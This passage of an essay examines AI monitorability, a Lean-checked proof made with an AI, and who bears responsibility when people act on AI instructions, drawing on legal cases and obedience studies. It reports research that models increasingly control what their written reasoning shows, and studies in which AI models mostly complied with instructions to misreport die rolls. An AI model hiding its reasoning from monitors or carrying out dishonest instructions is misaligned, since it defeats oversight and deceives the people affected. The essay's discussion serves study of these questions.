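Developers therefore look for other evidence of what a system is doing, such as its actions and the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In December the institute reported that this is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor the most advanced models are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers can't yet guarantee that their systems will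 always behave as intended.

Researchers at OpenAI similarly expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) examines how well models can reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Several ordinary ways of improving models increase one or the other, though these are imperfect measures.

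None of this shows that the newer models have worse aims. Mills (2026) points out in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer while also getting harder to monitor. The institute's work also mainly concerns agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, which have far more opportunity to do harm than an assistant that recommends one of two doses. That work matters more for someone who asks a general-purpose AI how to run her life. As such systems improve, she has more reason to think their answers are usually right, but the people who check their aims for her may become less able to do so.

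### Answers that people can check but couldn't have found

A person can sometimes confirm an AI's answer without knowing anything about the AI's record or aims. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had made it with Claude over several months. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only code, about 17 million lines. The code is in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step.

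A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after checking four things:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. The proof is valid according to several separate checking programs, so it doesn't depend on a bug in one of them.

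*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records one set of checks, which Sutherland ran with Claude's help. Claude's involvement is not worrying because the result does not depend on its word. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and got the same exported proof, and different programmers wrote the checkers in different languages.

People who accept the proof fit neither side of Wolff's contrast between the mathematician and the explorer. They don't yet see why the hypothesis is true, as a mathematician does when he follows a colleague's argument. Torres reports that the journalist Konstantin Kakaes expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it. But those who accept it aren't taking Claude's word for it, as they would have to take an explorer's. They rely on the checkers, which are much simpler than the AI and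 which other people can test. The proof would be just as good if it had come from a system that was usually wrong or designed to deceive them.

The first check needed the judgment of experts in Lean and number theory, who had to make sure that the formal statement was the right one, because a proof of the wrong statement would be useless. Getting the statement right is often the hardest part of answering a question about what someone should do. Before a program could prove that the smaller dose was right, somebody would have to define exactly what makes a dose right, including how to compare a bad night with a dangerous one. Even then, the proof would depend on how the woman's body responds to insulin.

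An assistant can still give her something to check. Most of her disagreements with the 99.9% version come from her own mistakes. If it shows her the number she probably got wrong, such as the carbohydrate count for her dinner, she can check the packet. She can recognise a mistake even if she couldn't have found it herself, so she could correct many of her 300 wrong answers without taking the assistant's word for the dose. The daughter deciding about her father's ventilator can't settle her question by checking a fact. An AI might point out something she had missed in his letters, and she could read it herself, but she would still have to decide what he would have wanted.

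## Who is responsible for acts done on an AI's instruction

Even with the 99.9% version, the woman will occasionally inject a wrong dose because the assistant named it. Wolff would hold her responsible for the mistake, even though she might feel that it wasn't really hers. He thinks people are responsible for what they do because they can choose, and deciding to obey doesn't remove that ability. They can only stop taking responsibility, meaning they no longer try to work out what they ought to do. In his view, people can put themselves in a position of mindless obedience, but even slaves are still morally responsible for their acts.

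Obeying an AI therefore doesn't transfer any responsibility. If the woman was responsible for her dose before she read the message, she is still responsible for it afterwards. Others may be responsible too, just as two thieves who carry a piano out of a house are each fully responsible for the theft. Being responsible doesn't necessarily mean she is to blame. Wolff says that responsible people sometimes act wrongly, and that what matters is whether they neglected to find out what was right.

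### Superior orders

International criminal law takes a similar view of soldiers. Under the charter of the Nuremberg tribunal, which tried leading Nazis after the Second World War, defendants were responsible for what they did on orders, though the judges could reduce their punishment. The Rome Statute (1998), the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. Under Article 33, an order excuses a defendant only if he was legally obliged to obey it, he didn't know it was unlawful, and it wasn't manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

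Someone who followed an AI would struggle to use even this narrow defence, because it requires a legal obligation to obey a government or a superior. Suppose a soldier follows a targeting program's instruction to fire on a building that turns out to be a hospital. He could invoke Article 33 only by relying on a human superior's order to follow the program.

When a soldier obeys a criminal order from an officer, a court can try them both. Refusing to excuse the soldier doesn't leave him to carry all the blame. But nobody can try or punish a targeting program, and there may be no officer to put in its place. The programmers may never have heard of the hospital, and the officer who issued the software didn't choose the target. They may be responsible for something else, such as poor testing, but none of them ordered the soldier to fire on that building. (Adams, who makes accepting responsibility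 a condition of authority, would add that the program had no right to give orders anyway.)

### The user, the makers or nobody

One view is that the user remains fully responsible, as she would with any other tool. Sparrow and Flenady quote Joanna Bryson, who thinks that damage done by a robot is ordinarily the operator's fault, unless the robot was badly made. This view suits a hammer, because the person holding it chooses what to hit. It is less convincing when the woman follows the assistant against her own calculation, because she controls whether to rely on it but can't see why it named that dose.

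Others spread responsibility more widely. Carissa Véliz, whom Sparrow and Flenady also quote, holds responsible everyone who designed, programmed, commissioned or implemented an algorithm, or was supposed to supervise it. In the insulin case, the company would answer for faults in the software, the clinic for its tests and instructions, and the woman for what she typed in and what she failed to notice. If the company knew an update had damaged the assistant but said nothing, it would deserve nearly all the blame for the wrong doses that followed.

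But perhaps nobody was careless. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that the makers and operators of a machine that learns from experience can't fully predict or control what it will do, so it would be unjust to hold them responsible for behaviour they couldn't foresee. He argued that the machine can't be responsible either. Sparrow later gave the example of an autonomous aircraft that commits a war crime. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes a version in which a general sends an aircraft to attack a metal factory, and its AI pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers instead.

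Critics reply that people can decide in advance who will answer for a machine. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that any responsibility gap would result from human choices rather than from the complexity of the technology. A company can agree to answer for harm it couldn't foresee, and in many countries the owner of a tiger must pay for any injury it causes, however strong the cage was. This is a good answer to who should pay, but not to who is to blame. If the owner took every precaution, making him pay doesn't show that he did anything wrong.

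The gap is also narrower when a person acts on an AI's instruction. The woman decides to inject each dose, whereas nobody decided to bomb the surrendering soldiers. As Anscombe pointed out, deferring is something people do, so there is always at least one person to ask for an explanation. If she has a good one, there may be nobody to blame for a wrong dose. That can be hard to accept, but there may also be nobody to blame when a medicine has a rare side effect that no trial could have revealed.

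### Vouching for a machine

Sparrow and Flenady think the same gap affects what people can learn from machines. They start from Robert Brandom's view that asserting something is an act in which the speaker commits herself to defending her claim with reasons and to behaving as if it were true. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old walks into a room and says the house is on fire, but doesn't really make the claim, because the child has no idea that a fire is a reason to run.

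If machines can't be responsible for anything they do, they can't make such commitments, so on this view they can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady compare an AI's output to the squawk of a parrot trained to say "That is red!" when it sees red things. They hold that the output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything until a person vouches for it. Usually a manufacturer or regulator has already done so, which is why people rarely notice the problem. If the output is wrong, whoever vouched for it has to answer for it. Replying that the machine said so is only an attempt at an excuse and doesn't justify the claim.

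Brandom allows that anyone who knows the parrot is reliable can infer from its squawk that something red is nearby. Sparrow and Flenady likewise accept that a person with a record of sound judgment may be able to vouch for a machine because she has seen it work reliably, even if she can't fully explain how it works. The woman with diabetes has the assistant's record and the clinic's tests, so their argument doesn't stop her from relying on it. But it does imply that "The assistant told me to" would be an incomplete answer if her doctor asked why she took the smaller dose. A better answer would be that when she and the assistant disagree, it is right about nine times out of ten, and that she looked for signs of a fault and found none.

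Sparrow and Flenady also worry that institutions will hold people responsible for outputs they never agreed to vouch for and can't check. A hospital might do this by making its nurses sign for every dose its software recommends. The signature puts a name on the form but doesn't enable the nurse to explain the dose. The same problem arises in war. They point out that it would be no improvement if an AI only listed targets and people attacked them as a matter of routine.

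### Three ways to get a dose wrong

Here, a person is responsible for an act if she is the right person to ask why she did it. She is blameworthy if she acted badly and has no good excuse. The insulin figures help to distinguish responsibility from blameworthiness.

On 35 evenings in 1,000, the woman will follow the 95% version of the assistant when it is wrong and her own calculation is right. She is responsible for the wrong dose, but she isn't to blame, because she had an 89% chance of getting the right one. Her good reason for relying on the assistant gives her a justification, which is better than an excuse because someone who offers an excuse usually admits to having acted badly. She would have an excuse if low blood sugar had made her misread the screen.

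She is justified only in cases the assistant's track record covers. The assistant was right 95% of the time when it had the correct patient's data, so she can't cite that figure in her defense if her husband's name was at the top of the screen and she never looked.

Suppose she overrides the assistant and is wrong. On an ordinary evening when they disagree, her own answer has an 11% chance of being right. When she feels certain, this rises to 27%, because she is right on 21 of the 78 evenings when they disagree and she feels certain. Overriding the assistant on that feeling is therefore a bad bet, though not a crazy one, even if she turns out to be right. But if she overrode it because she had started taking steroid tablets, she may have acted sensibly even if the larger dose was too much. Whether she was right or wrong about the dose doesn't settle whether she decided well. Since she mostly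 risks her own health, it seems more natural to call a careless override foolish than blameworthy, unless she has a child to look after that night.

Suppose a nurse makes the same choices for a patient, and she is also right 70% of the time when she decides alone. Her position is different because she owes the patient an explanation if she follows the software and it is wrong. She should be able to say that the hospital tested the software on patients like him, that she entered his readings correctly and that she checked for warning signs. If all this is true, he has no complaint against her, though he may have one against the hospital.

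If the nurse trusts her own arithmetic and overrides the software on a hunch, she exposes the patient to an 89% chance of the wrong dose. The woman may take that risk with her own body, but the nurse has no right to take it with the patient's. She is blameworthy even if her dose happens to be right. The software's record therefore helps give her a duty to follow its instructions on ordinary evenings, but she owes that duty to the patient.

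The nurse can still be to blame if she follows the software. Suppose she notices something, perhaps a new prescription, that makes it 60% likely that the software is wrong, and she has no time to ask a doctor. Over 100 such evenings, she would give 60 right doses by overriding it and 40 by following it. But if the hospital investigates every override that goes wrong and accepts "I followed the system" without question, she would face 40 investigations for overriding it and none for following it. A nurse who wanted to keep her job would follow it, and 20 more patients would get the wrong dose than if she had overridden it.

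Chiodo (2021), in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)*, describes a similar motive in a university committee that assesses publications. The committee keeps using an automated system that often mishandles unusual cases. Chiodo, who has served on the committee for years, thinks this is partly because members want to be able to blame the system for mistakes. This is one person's reading of one committee, but the motive is probably familiar to people who have disputed something with a call centre.

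### Lawyers who trusted AI

Courts have begun to deal with professionals who relied on AI, and many of the decisions concern lawyers who cited cases that don't exist. In June 2025, the High Court in London decided two such matters together, *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* and *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. In the second, a client had researched the law partly with AI tools, and his solicitor used the results without checking them. Of the 45 cases they cited, 18 didn't exist.

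The judges held that lawyers who use AI for research must check its output against authoritative sources. The same duty applies when a lawyer relies on somebody else's AI research, just as it would if he relied on a trainee's work. They treated the solicitor as responsible and at fault for the false citations, and referred him to his professional regulator. But they didn't think his conduct met the test for contempt of court, because negligence isn't enough. He would have had to know the material was false, or at least not honestly believe it was true.

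In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (September 2025), the California Court of Appeal fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had written the drafts himself, improved them with ChatGPT, and then checked them for errors with other AI tools. He said he hadn't known that such systems could invent quotations. The court held that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file, wherever it came from. It declined to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because its lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

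Neither lawyer had the woman's justification. They had no good record to rely on, and they could have looked up each case in a few minutes. A duty to check everything makes sense when checking is quick and more reliable than the source. The nurse can't look up the right dose for tonight, and checking the software against her own calculation would mean using the less reliable source to correct the more reliable one. A court that judged her by the lawyers' standard would have to decide what counts as checking. It could reasonably expect her to confirm the patient's name and the readings she entered, but not to reach the same dose by herself.

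### Whom people hold responsible

People seem to hold a person less responsible for a decision when an AI was more involved in it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision* describes an experiment in which participants read about a legal decision with low, moderate or high AI involvement. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating of the human's responsibility fell from 5.56 with low involvement to 3.87 with high involvement, while their rating of the AI's responsibility rose from 1.99 to 4.76. Part of this shift may be reasonable, since the scenarios also differed in how much authority the human had and how far she could intervene.

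The AI gained more responsibility in these ratings than the human lost, so participants didn't treat responsibility as a fixed amount to divide up. Some studies fix the amount in advance. Participants in one such study had to divide 100% of the responsibility among five agents, so giving the AI more left less for the others. That study, *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more when they see it as having a mind. To encourage participants to see it that way, the researchers named the AI Tony and described him as a fun-loving guy who plays the guitar. A company could presumably shift blame from itself to its software by describing the software in similarly human terms.

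### Following instructions from machines

Experiments modelled on Milgram's have tested whether people obey robots. Grzyb, Maj and Doliński (2023), in *Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm*, had either a professor or a robot tell participants to give electric shocks to someone in the next room. Nobody received a shock, and Science in Poland reports that researchers may now repeat such experiments only up to a supposed 150 volts. Obedience was very high in both groups, with no difference between them. But each group had only 20 people, so the experiment could probably have detected only a large difference.

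In a later experiment at the same university, participants did the dull task of changing the extensions of computer files while a robot or a human urged them to continue whenever they slowed down. According to SWPS University, 63% obeyed the robot and 75% the human. Those working under the robot took an average of 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 under the human. This suggests that people are somewhat less willing to exert themselves for a machine, but the experiment is weak evidence about responsibility because renaming files harms nobody.

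People may also follow a machine that gives no orders. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with simulated drone strikes. In the first, 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or ally symbols and had to recall how one had been marked. A robot then gave its opinion, and the participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs, but they didn't know that its opinions were random. When it disagreed with them, they still reversed their decision about whether to kill in 61.9% of cases. Their accuracy in identifying targets fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, barely better than guessing.

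The participants' behaviour was more reasonable than it seems, since they had no way to discover that the robot was guessing, and those who changed their minds had been less confident to begin with. But they were reminded, truthfully, that the decision was theirs, and most of the time they still followed the robot. This suggests that such a reminder from an AI may not be enough to leave people in charge.

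The same seems to hold for moral questions. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. Some participants first heard four other people, secretly working for the researchers, give answers that went against what most of the control group chose. Others heard the same answers from what they thought was an AI. The supposed AI influenced people about as much as the human majority did when it gave a sentence or two of reasoning, but less when it gave only its answer. So some participants may have been convinced by the reasons, and Wolff wouldn't count that as obedience.

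It is hard to predict who will defer to an AI. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, surveyed 610 people in Italy, most of them under 26, between 2022 and 2024. "Algority" is their word for the tendency to treat algorithms as authorities where one might otherwise defer to human experts. People who trusted automation more were more willing to defer to AI, but only weakly (correlations of 0.26 or below). The survey also measured respect for authority, partly by asking whether respondents would obey a commanding officer they disagreed with. Those who scored higher on this measure were very slightly less inclined to want an AI involved in judging them at a criminal trial. People who respect human authority therefore don't seem more willing to defer to machines, at least in what they say about imaginary cases.

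The best-known recent experiments on AI and dishonesty study people instructing an AI, rather than an AI instructing people. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments. In the first main study, 597 people saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves, and others had a simple program report them.

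| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | About 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for the program | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train it | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures among those who did. The standard behind the last figure is slightly harsh, because the researchers counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as cheating at least partly. But their main findings held when they measured the size of the reported rolls instead. People apparently found it easier to cheat when they didn't have to state the lie explicitly, but they were just as responsible for it, since they knew what the dial was for.

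In later studies, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for AI models and for other people. When told to cheat as much as possible on the die rolls, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time. All four models, which are now old, complied less often when they were explicitly forbidden to misreport.

The people who received such instructions were more like someone following an AI. They could earn more by complying, but across the die-roll study and a similar one on tax, they carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. Many evidently didn't think being told to lie made lying acceptable. However, their instructions came from other people, so we don't know how many would have refused an AI.
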